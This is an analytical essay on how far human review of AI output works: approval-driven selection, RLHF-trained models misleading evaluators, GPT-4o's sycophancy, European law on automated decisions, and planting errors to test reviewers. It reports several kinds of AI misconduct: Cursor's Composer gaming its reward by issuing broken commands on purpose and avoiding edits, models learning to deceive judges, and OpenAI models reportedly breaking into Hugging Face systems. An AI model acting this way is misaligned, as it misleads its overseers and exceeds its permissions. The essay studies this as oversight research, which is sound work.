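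In both screening and bail, people were useful mostly when they overruled the machine's alarms. Swedish radiologists declined to recall about 400 of the women whom the AI had rated extra-high risk, without a rise in interval cancers. The Dane County judge, deciding without the score, disagreed with it in 284 cases and was more lenient in 195 of them. When German radiologists flagged a scan that the AI had classified as normal, they were almost always wrong.

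This is probably because designers make such systems cautious, so most of the mistakes left for a person to correct are false alarms. A hospital could then let radiologists dismiss the AI's warnings and stop asking them to search the scans the AI has passed. If somebody later raises the AI's threshold to reduce false alarms, more of its mistakes will be missed cancers, and the hospital would have to test that division of work again.

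## Does a human check keep its force as the system around it adapts?

A replacement test shows what a reviewer contributes at the time of the test. A year later, the company may have a newer planner, three times as many invoices and a finance director who wants payments to go out faster. The reviewer may catch a much smaller share of the errors, even though nobody decided to weaken her check.

### Selecting for approval

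Suppose the company tries two planners on a thousand invoices each and keeps the one whose proposals the reviewer rejects less often. Planner X makes obvious mistakes, such as duplicate payments, and she catches 80% of them. Planner Y makes more mistakes, but they are subtle, and she catches only 20%. For simplicity, assume she never rejects a correct payment.

| | Planner X | Planner Y |
|---|---|---|
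| Wrong payments proposed | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong payments rejected | 24 | 8 |
| Approval rate | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Wrong payments sent | 6 | 32 |

The company uses the reviewer's approvals to choose a planner, so it keeps planner Y, whose errors she can't see. Nobody meant to deceive her, but planner Y gets more than five times as many wrong payments past her.

Drexler analysed a version of this problem for AI systems that give advice. Let v be the value of the outcome if the client follows the advice, and p the probability that she follows it. If ignoring the advice is worth nothing, an adviser optimised for results maximises p × v, so it can raise its score by raising p, for example by exaggerating the benefits. An adviser optimised for results *given acceptance* maximises v alone. The outcome of following the advice doesn't depend on how likely the client was to follow it, so persuading her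 doesn't raise the score.

Suppose an adviser can recommend either a new supplier or a familiar one. The new supplier would save more money, but managers are wary of it.

| Recommendation | Saving if accepted (v) | Chance of acceptance (p) | p × v |
|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier, described accurately | £100,000 | 40% | £40,000 |
| Familiar supplier, described accurately | £70,000 | 90% | £63,000 |
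| New supplier, with its risks left out | £100,000 | 80% | £80,000 |

An adviser optimised for results on the assumption that its advice is accepted will recommend the new supplier. It gains nothing by leaving out the risks, since its score is £100,000 whether or not it mentions them. An adviser optimised for actual results will recommend the familiar supplier if it has to be accurate. If it can mislead the managers, it will recommend the new supplier and leave out the risks.

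The misleading recommendation could harm the company even though it has the highest expected saving, because the £100,000 is the adviser's own estimate. If that estimate is wrong, the adviser has removed the managers' doubts, which were protecting the company.

Drexler's solution is harder to apply to a log of past decisions. Suppose managers accept the new supplier only at sites where they know it is reliable. The log will show good results for it, and an adviser trained on those results will overrate it at other sites. Developers need to know what would happen if people followed the advice, which can differ from what happened in the cases where people chose to follow it.

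Drexler also expected competition to work against his solution. If developers measure success by demand for their systems' advice, the most appealing advice will prevail even when it is harmful, just as false news stories can attract the most attention. He wrote that unless something counteracts this, competition will often favour systems that strongly manipulate people's choices. The company that chose planner Y created this kind of pressure without training anything.

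Some developers train models directly on whether people accept their output. Cursor's Tab tool suggests a programmer's next edit, which she can accept with one key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the training reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore learns to show only suggestions with a better than 25% chance of acceptance.

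The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If both are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and most of the suggestions that disappeared were ones they would have rejected. Training on approval seems fairly safe here, since programmers can usually see at once whether a suggestion is what they were about to type.

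### When approval and correctness come apart

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used reinforcement learning from human feedback, or close imitations of it, to train models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each output. They approved more outputs after the models were trained, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. They also mistook wrong outputs for right ones more often. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

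The story results now look doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model, which scored the answers, was not given the stories, so training could teach a model to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

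When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three original settings and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They found that inputs in the programming task had been shortened too, but would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of that task's result.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes Wen and colleagues' reply. They say that shortened inputs are common in practice and that they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check long documents.

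The critics seem right that the story experiment doesn't show what ordinary training does. But many checkpoints are in the situation the reply describes. A finance reviewer who sees only the planner's summary is much like a reward model that never saw the story. If developers train the planner on her approvals, they will reward convincing summaries whether or not the payments are correct.

### When approvals become training data

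Mitchell and colleagues argue that training a system on human approvals becomes more dangerous as reviewers tire, because the reviewer becomes "the exploitable part of the reward channel". A simple model shows when this would happen.

Suppose a planner finds a discrepancy in an invoice and can mention it or omit it. When the reviewer is alert, she approves 90% of proposals that mention a discrepancy, because she can resolve it quickly, and 60% of those that omit one, because she often finds it herself and loses patience. When she is tired, she approves 70% of proposals that mention a discrepancy, because it means more work, and 95% of those that omit one.

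If she is tired for a share t of her decisions, the approval rates are:

- discrepancy mentioned: 90% − 20% × t
- discrepancy left out: 60% + 35% × t

The rates are equal when t is about 55%. Training on her approvals makes the planner more candid when t is lower, but when t is higher, it teaches the planner to leave out discrepancies, which gives her even less reason to pay attention.

There is good evidence for parts of this loop. In April 2025, OpenAI made several changes to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.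 The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI doesn't isolate their effect.

User approval also helped the update get released. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. This case supports the claim that approvals affect training, but not the claim that fatigue leads to bad approvals, since these users may have liked being agreed with.

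Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. At that rate, a company that tests its reviewers once a month could go more than a hundred versions between tests.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, twice learned to exploit its scoring. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent issued a broken command, so the agent learned to issue one deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed this while monitoring how often the agent edited code, and changed the reward.

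Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. They also report measures stricter than a click on "approve", such as whether the agent's edits stay in the code, though an edit with a subtle bug also stays if nobody notices the bug. Both exploits they describe took advantage of the scoring rules rather than inattentive users, so neither shows whether careless approvals have the effect that Mitchell and colleagues predict.

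Human feedback might also cause problems within a single session, before any retraining. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if each round of human input makes a model more inclined to agree, oversight could worsen the problem it is supposed to correct.

Nobody appears to have measured the whole loop, in which reviewers' fatigue affects the agent's training and that training then weakens review. One way to test it would be to train two copies of an agent, one on approvals from the first half-hour of people's sessions and the other on approvals from several hours in. Fresh reviewers could then check both copies' work for errors. If they caught a smaller share of the second copy's errors, that would be direct evidence for the loop.

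### Pressure to save time and money

People also give up checks just to save time, like the programmers who let every command starting with "python" run without a prompt. The pressure to do this grows as AI gets faster.

Suppose a programmer takes ten hours to write a feature and a colleague takes two hours to review it. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the total falls from 12 hours to 3, and review goes from a sixth of the total to two thirds. Speeding up the writing further could save at most one more hour, while cutting the review to 30 minutes would save an hour and a half. The part of a process that you don't speed up limits how fast the whole can get, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

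Drexler accepted that speed would push people out of some decisions, such as those in missile defence and high-frequency trading. But he expected them to keep strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, there is more time and the criteria are less clear. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a person loses little by choosing among them. Someone in a hurry can pick one quickly, or approve in advance a strategy that allows fast responses. Giving up that choice would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits, so he expected senior people to keep it.

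He similarly argued that people could stop doing most AI research without giving up control of it. They slow the work down if they take part in every step, but they can set goals or watch for danger from outside the process.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo disagreed in *Comments on CAIS* ("comprehensive AI services", Drexler's name for his model). He argued that there is no reason to have a CEO who can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another's implementation of it. Companies would then merge their separate AI services into one system that makes decisions, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

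Drexler gives good reasons why keeping a person in charge would have few drawbacks, but they don't show that her decisions would change anything. Suppose an AI ranks five strategies and the CEO always picks the top one. She has kept her authority, as Drexler predicted, but the company would do the same if a rule picked the top strategy automatically. To make a difference, she must sometimes choose another strategy. That improves the outcome only if she has a good reason, such as knowing or valuing something the ranking left out.

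Wei Dai, another AI safety researcher, worried that people might make those choices badly, because AI could quickly put them in situations unlike any in which their judgement has worked before. He thought Drexler's report concentrated on what people might choose to do with AI and paid too little attention to designing combinations of people and AI that are safe overall. Another commenter suggested building AI services to help, for example by predicting how disruptive a new technology would be. Dai replied that there is little data to train such a service on, and that it would be hard to know whether to trust its answers.

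The **gradual disempowerment** argument, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues published in 2025, extends the problem from single companies to whole societies. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, companies and governments have less reason to serve people, and those that hold back from using AI are at a competitive disadvantage. Even if a CEO wanted to keep her authority, her firm might lose to firms that hand more decisions to AI. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because the changes it describes could take many years.

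### Who does the work at AI companies?

AI companies are a good early test of these predictions because they use their own systems heavily. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports figures from the prospectus that Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and engineers increasingly direct and review its work instead of writing code line by line. The amount of code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

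Infobae points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution or give the share of code that goes into use without human changes. Other companies also report large shares of AI-written code. Google, for example, reports 75%, up from 25% in October 2024. But Thubron cautions in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* that companies count different things.

The 45-fold increase matters more for human review than the 90% does. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need 45 hours a day to keep up at the same pace. If she did nothing else for eight hours, she would get through only about 18% of the code. Some of the extra code may need little reading, but people can't be reviewing all of it as they did before.

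Part of the reviewing has therefore also moved to AI. ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself* reports that in February 2026 Krieger, the head of Anthropic Labs, described Claude as a "super tough grader" that finds security problems in his pull requests. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits. These are some of the monitoring tasks that Drexler thought people could keep without slowing research down.

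People still seem to lead most of Anthropic's research and development. Ghaffary reported in September 2026 (*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*) that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of that work, up from effectively nothing at the start of the year. This rapid change doesn't contradict Drexler, who expected AI to automate research while people kept the strategic decisions.

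Claude is also getting better at deciding what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment testing whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. If the score is the share of cases where Claude chose better, a researcher with the final say has to recognise the other 36%. Otherwise the project would do better by always following Claude. Ngo makes the same argument about the CEO on a larger scale.

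The evidence on gradual disempowerment is mixed. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so the company still needs people. But since April 2026, the value of its monthly internal use of Claude, at customer prices, has exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding stock.

People at these companies can still make decisions that slow the companies down. Ghaffary also reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The pause is evidence against the strongest claim, that competition leaves people no choice. It is weaker evidence about everyday strategic decisions, where nothing has visibly gone wrong and accepting the AI's first suggestion is easiest.

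## What does the law count as human involvement, and who is blamed when it is nominal?

Companies in a hurry may keep a human step mainly because they believe the law requires one. The main European rules set different requirements for the reviewer, so whether signing everything in seconds is enough depends on which law applies.

Most of these rules protect individuals from unfair decisions by machines, so they wouldn't affect the invoice pipeline, where the risk is that the company pays a fraudulent invoice. Suppose the company also sells to the public and lets customers pay in instalments. An AI model scores each credit application and recommends accepting or refusing it. The finance reviewer has to confirm every recommendation before it takes effect. She spends three seconds on each and has never changed one.

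### Is the decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about a person that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing credit. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. It must also tell them that the decision is automated and explain the logic behind it.

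If a reviewer's signature is enough to make a decision human, the company escapes these duties. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). As the Spanish authority (AEPD) describes their test in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, oversight must be more than "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority expects the reviewer to look beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

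Nobody can consider an applicant's data in three seconds, so our reviewer almost certainly fails this test. Her record of never changing a recommendation wouldn't by itself prove that she fails it. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took the same view in guidance described in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Under that guidance, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system *and* can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

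In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for suspected fraud as automated. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

A reviewer who thinks about each case but usually follows the machine is harder to classify. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used an algorithm to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but often followed the algorithm. The EDPS considers a process automated in effect if the person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, though it doesn't offer this as an interpretation of the law. The standard is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing the officer's reasons, which a log doesn't record.

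Even if our reviewer's signature doesn't count, the credit decisions aren't necessarily illegal. The company could argue that it needs automated decisions to offer instalment contracts, though it would have to show that they're necessary and not just convenient. Because it thought a person was making the decisions, it probably never told customers about the automation or gave them a way to contest a refusal, and those omissions are more likely to have broken the law.

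Breaking Article 22 can lead to a large fine. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber was fined for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts and telling drivers too little about it. Uber has appealed. The Dutch authority found that these decisions were fully automated, so the case doesn't show how it would treat decisions with a nominal human reviewer.

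### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks a score that predicts whether a person will repay. It argued that it made no decisions, because the banks decided whom to lend to. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, disagreed and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

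Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court as saying that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them, leaving a gap in the applicant's protection.

The court ruled on the score itself, which makes the judgment broader than Chiodo and colleagues suggest. They describe it as a ruling about the bank's reviewer, who considered nothing except the score. If our company bought its scores from an outside agency and the reviewer confirmed all of them, the agency would probably be making automated decisions too.

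The ruling does not say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the German court's description of how banks used the scores. The phrase "in almost all cases" describes only how often the decision matched the score, so it is unclear whether the score would still count as the decision if a bank employee studied each file and usually found the score right.

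### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March, says human reviewers should take the relevant data into account and review the decision while they can still change it. They should also have the authority to reach a different result and enough training to understand the system's limitations. These criteria apply to every decision, so checking a sample isn't enough, and neither is having designed the system.

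Our reviewer signs in time and has the power to refuse, but she would fail because she doesn't assess anything. This conclusion seems fairly safe, though the ICO may still change the details. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that a code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect until 2027.

Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. If it doesn't use such information, the company could admit that its credit decisions are automated, stop collecting signatures, tell customers how it decides, and let them contest a refusal before a person. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines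 Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) warns that Uber's process wouldn't necessarily have been legal in Britain either, because these safeguards are compulsory.

Some employers may already fall short of this standard without knowing it. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's view that recruiters will need more safeguards than the ICO's evidence suggests they have.

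### Effective oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Systems that judge whether individuals are creditworthy are high-risk, but systems that detect financial fraud are exempt from that category, so the invoice checker would probably fall outside Article 14.

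None of this applies yet. The rules were due to cover credit scoring from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems in use before these dates are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. If our company installs its credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, Article 14 may never apply to it.

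If it does apply, the developer could comply even if the reviewer signs everything, because a well-designed screen lets her override the model whether or not she ever does. The company is in a weaker position because, even if it trained her and gave her authority, a workload that leaves three seconds per application is hard to describe as support. Neither article sets a minimum review time or catch rate, so it isn't clear when poor oversight becomes illegal.

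Article 14 may also require a different kind of involvement from Article 22. Baum and Laux note that many people read Article 22 as requiring a gate, but argue that Article 14 requires someone who can correct the process from outside. A person who watches credit decisions and can reverse them might satisfy Article 14 even if she doesn't approve each one. But the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so the company has to satisfy both articles. The table gives the likely result for four ways of reviewing credit decisions, assuming the AI Act applies.

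| What the reviewer does | Solely automated under EU or UK rules? | Effective oversight under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Signs everything in three seconds | Almost certainly | Probably not |
| Studies each application and decides | Probably not | Probably, if she can also stop the system |
| Studies only applications the model flags | Yes, for the rest | Unsettled |
| Watches for problems and can reverse any decision | Yes, for decisions she doesn't examine | Possibly |

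These rules mostly concern what the reviewer does and could do, while a replacement test concerns the outcomes. A reviewer who studies every file and always agrees with the model would probably satisfy Article 22, even though automatic approval would produce the same decisions. The ICO comes closest to an outcome test. In its draft, it asks for review that has an "actual impact on the outcome", but it doesn't ask companies to measure that impact.

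### Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require meaningful human input. Green argued that the whole approach is mistaken, because people often can't do the oversight these policies demand and because the demand makes flawed algorithms look acceptable.

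Suppose a welfare office buys software that wrongly accuses people of fraud. When critics complain, the office can reply that an official makes the final decision. If the official can't spot the wrong accusations, the software does as much harm as it would without her, but its accusations now carry her approval. The office and the software's seller can then both blame her for the errors.

The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions and the programmers who approved planted commands are good evidence for the first objection. But the evidence doesn't support a general rule that people can't oversee algorithms. For example, the judge in Dane County made fewer errors than the risk score would have alone. The second objection is harder to test, because we would need to know which algorithms governments would have rejected without a promise of human oversight.

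Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to review both. This fits the mixed evidence well, because it would allow an arrangement like Dane County's and block one like our credit reviewer's.

### Designing for fallible reviewers

Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable but draws a different conclusion. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Laux argues that democracies have long managed fallible officials by building distrust into their institutions. Officials must give reasons, serve limited terms, share decisions and answer to courts. Laux proposes applying similar principles to the people who oversee AI.

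In our company, the reviewer might have to write a reason for each refusal, colleagues might rotate through the job, and someone else might re-examine a sample of her decisions. If she had to write reasons, she could no longer sign each refusal in three seconds. But she might copy the model's explanation, and a colleague who sees the same score may make the same mistake. Laux's principles make it easier to discover that oversight has failed, but they don't ensure that it succeeds. They are compatible with Green's proposal, since an agency could test such a system before adopting it.

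### Someone to appeal to

Another reply to Green is that a duty to involve people gives those affected someone to appeal to. An applicant may know that the unpaid debt on her file belongs to someone with the same name. Running the model on the file again won't reveal the mistake, but a person who hears her objection can check. That gives the reviewer evidence from outside the system, which reviewers lack when they confirm scores.

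This is a good argument for human review on request, but not for a routine signature. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes "human involvement", which happens while the company makes the decision, from "human intervention", which happens afterwards, when somebody asks for it. The right to intervention applies only if the decision was solely automated. So if a regulator wrongly accepts our reviewer's signatures as meaningful involvement, applicants lose their legal right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

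An appeal also helps only those who make one. If a lender wrongly refuses 100 applicants and 5% of them appeal, the rate Cigna expected from its patients, a perfect appeals reviewer will correct five refusals. The other 95 applicants will go without credit, and many won't know that the refusal was a mistake.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over the system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

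One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane while flying it by hand. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors. Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in a confusing emergency.

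After the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the human operator but not the company, although investigators criticised Uber's safety culture and its software wasn't designed to recognise a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of the victim's family. The operator was partly to blame because she wasn't watching the road, but Uber had designed a job that left her with nothing to do for 19 minutes except hold her hands near the wheel.

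In a more ordinary example from Chiodo and colleagues, two men allegedly took guns into the Melbourne Cricket Ground in April 2025, although an AI scanner there flagged visitors for guards to search. Early accounts blamed human error by the guards. Chiodo and colleagues suggest the guards may have been tired and may have stopped trusting a scanner that kept flagging people without weapons.

Data protection law gives the reviewer some protection, because its duties fall on the company. Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, reports the regulator's warning that companies remain responsible for personal data even when AI acts autonomously. The credit company therefore can't make the reviewer pay its fine. It can still discipline her, though, and documenting her competence to satisfy the law makes her easier to blame, because the records will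 show that a trained employee with full authority approved the decision.

### Does clear responsibility make a system harder to understand?

Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is an "unavoidable" trade-off between knowing who is responsible for a result and being able to explain it. If the reviewer acts only at the end, everyone can see what she did, but she may be confirming a score she doesn't understand. If she responds to queries from the model throughout, she sees more of its reasoning and can correct it. But her responses affect the next queries, which affect her later responses, so after a wrong refusal it may be impossible to separate her contribution from the model's.

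They support this claim with an argument about computation, not an experiment. A program that can ask a person any number of questions has more possible paths, so it is harder to predict. They then equate predicting what a program will do with explaining what it did, but these are different tasks. For example, anyone with a record of the moves in a chess game can replay it, even though the game was hard to predict.

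In Chiodo and colleagues' formal account, the program always does the same thing when the reviewer gives the same answers. If the company keeps a record of those answers, it can change one, run the program again and see whether the applicant is still refused. This fails if the changed answer leads to a question the reviewer never faced, because nobody knows what she would have said. Chiodo and colleagues are therefore right that close involvement can make responsibility harder to trace, but a good record makes some of it traceable.

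Some arrangements also provide both explanation and clear responsibility. In Dane County, the judge can see how the points add up to a high score, and everyone knows that the final decision was hers. Our credit company provides neither. The reviewer can't explain the score, and although her signature makes her easy to blame, it doesn't show that she influenced the decision or that blaming her is correct.

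The law can also assign responsibility when nobody can trace the cause. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Workers had often breathed the fibres at several jobs, and doctors couldn't tell which employer's fibres had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords held that each employer who had materially increased the risk was liable for a share of the damages, so an employer responsible for 30% of a worker's exposure would pay 30%. Parliament soon allowed mesothelioma victims to claim the full amount from any one of those employers.

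Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat failures of human oversight in a similar way. A wrongly refused applicant would not then have to prove that a longer review would have changed the decision. The company could be liable because giving reviewers three seconds per application had made a wrong refusal more likely.

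## How can a nominal check be repaired, and when should it be dropped?

A company that finds its reviewer signing everything in three seconds can try to make her check work, or it can stop asking for her signature. It should first find out whether her rejections stop anything. If the reject button isn't connected, or payments can go out by another route, an engineer has to fix that, and training the reviewer would waste money. If her rejections take effect, the company needs to know how many errors she catches, which usually means planting known errors among the items she reviews.

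### Planting known errors

Airports routinely use threat image projection (TIP), which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the pictures of passengers' bags and tells screeners straight away when they have spotted one. Many airports also use it to measure performance, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few of the false images have to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work. At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the false images on average.

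For invoices, the company could plant an error by changing the account number or total on a copy of a real invoice. It also has to measure how often the reviewer rejects correct invoices, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests software that reviews scientific papers, and its design is worth copying. Each paper comes in four copies. One is clean and is used to measure false alarms, while the other three each contain four errors, one of each type. Across these three copies, each type of error appears once in subtle, once in clear and once in blatant form.

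Keeping the errors sparse matters because of the low-prevalence effect. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists who read a set of mammograms with unusually many cancers caught a much larger share of the cancers than the original routine screening had, but also raised more false alarms.

### What can 14 catches out of 100 decide?

Suppose the reviewer rejects 14 of 100 planted errors. The 95% interval for her catch rate is then about 9% to 22%. The earlier calculation assumed that 1% of actions are harmful and cost £1,000 each, and that she wrongly blocks 3% of the others at £10 each. On those figures, a review is worth between about £0.55 and £1.90, which pays for about one to four minutes of her time at £30 an hour.

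| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does she do better than someone who rejects 3% of items at random? | Yes, since that person would catch only about 3% of the errors |
| Can she be the only protection against a serious harm? | No, since she probably misses at least 78% of such errors |
| Would a classifier that catches 89% of the same errors do better? | Yes, for errors of this kind, if it doesn't block many more good items |
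| Is her review worth its cost? | Yes if it takes less than a minute, no if it takes more than four, unclear in between |
| Is she worse than a colleague who caught 20? | Unclear, since the difference could easily be chance |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many planted errors. If she caught 56 out of 400, the interval would run from about 11% to 18%.

Collecting that many is slow. If a company has a thousand invoices a month and 30 are wrong, it can add ten planted errors without changing her work much, because the share of wrong invoices rises only from 3% to 4%. At that pace it needs ten months to plant 100, and by then it may have a different planner. If it plants all 100 in one month, about 12% of her invoices will be wrong, and she will be more watchful than usual, so the results won't reflect her normal work. The company could combine the results of ten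 reviewers, but that gives only their average.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images, the screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where nobody would hide it. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. A screener who learns to recognise such flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

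*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compared how often automated checks caught planted and real errors in a system that turns questions into database queries. The checks stopped between 70% and 100% of planted errors, depending on the type, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the system produced itself. They also stopped roughly a third to two fifths of the correct answers, so they may have been little better than chance at picking out real errors. The planted errors came from the same checklist as the checks, which probably explains much of the difference. A company has the same problem if it plants only errors its reviewers already know to look for. It would do better to plant copies of errors it discovered only after review, for example when a supplier complained.

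Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search screens full of letters for a rare target, such as a T among Ls. In one experiment, students found 68.7% of the rare targets normally and 74.4% when the researchers mixed in extra screens that contained a target, with no increase in false alarms.

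But when students had to look for both Ts and Os, adding extra targets of only one kind made them no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the extra targets drew people's eyes to similar-looking things. So if a company plants only duplicate invoices, its reviewer will probably get better at spotting duplicates but no better at spotting fraud. And if planting keeps the reviewer alert, the measured catch rate holds only while the planting continues.

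### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If the reviewer approves wrong amounts because seeing the planner's figure first anchors her judgment, the company can hide that figure until she has entered her own from the purchase order and delivery note.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays of animals. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, while others recorded their own diagnosis first and could then revise it. On the findings where experts rarely disagree, those who judged first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% versus 62%), but slightly less often when it was right (94% versus 96%). The experiment was too small to establish differences of this size, but we would expect this pattern, since people who are less influenced by advice also follow less of the good advice.

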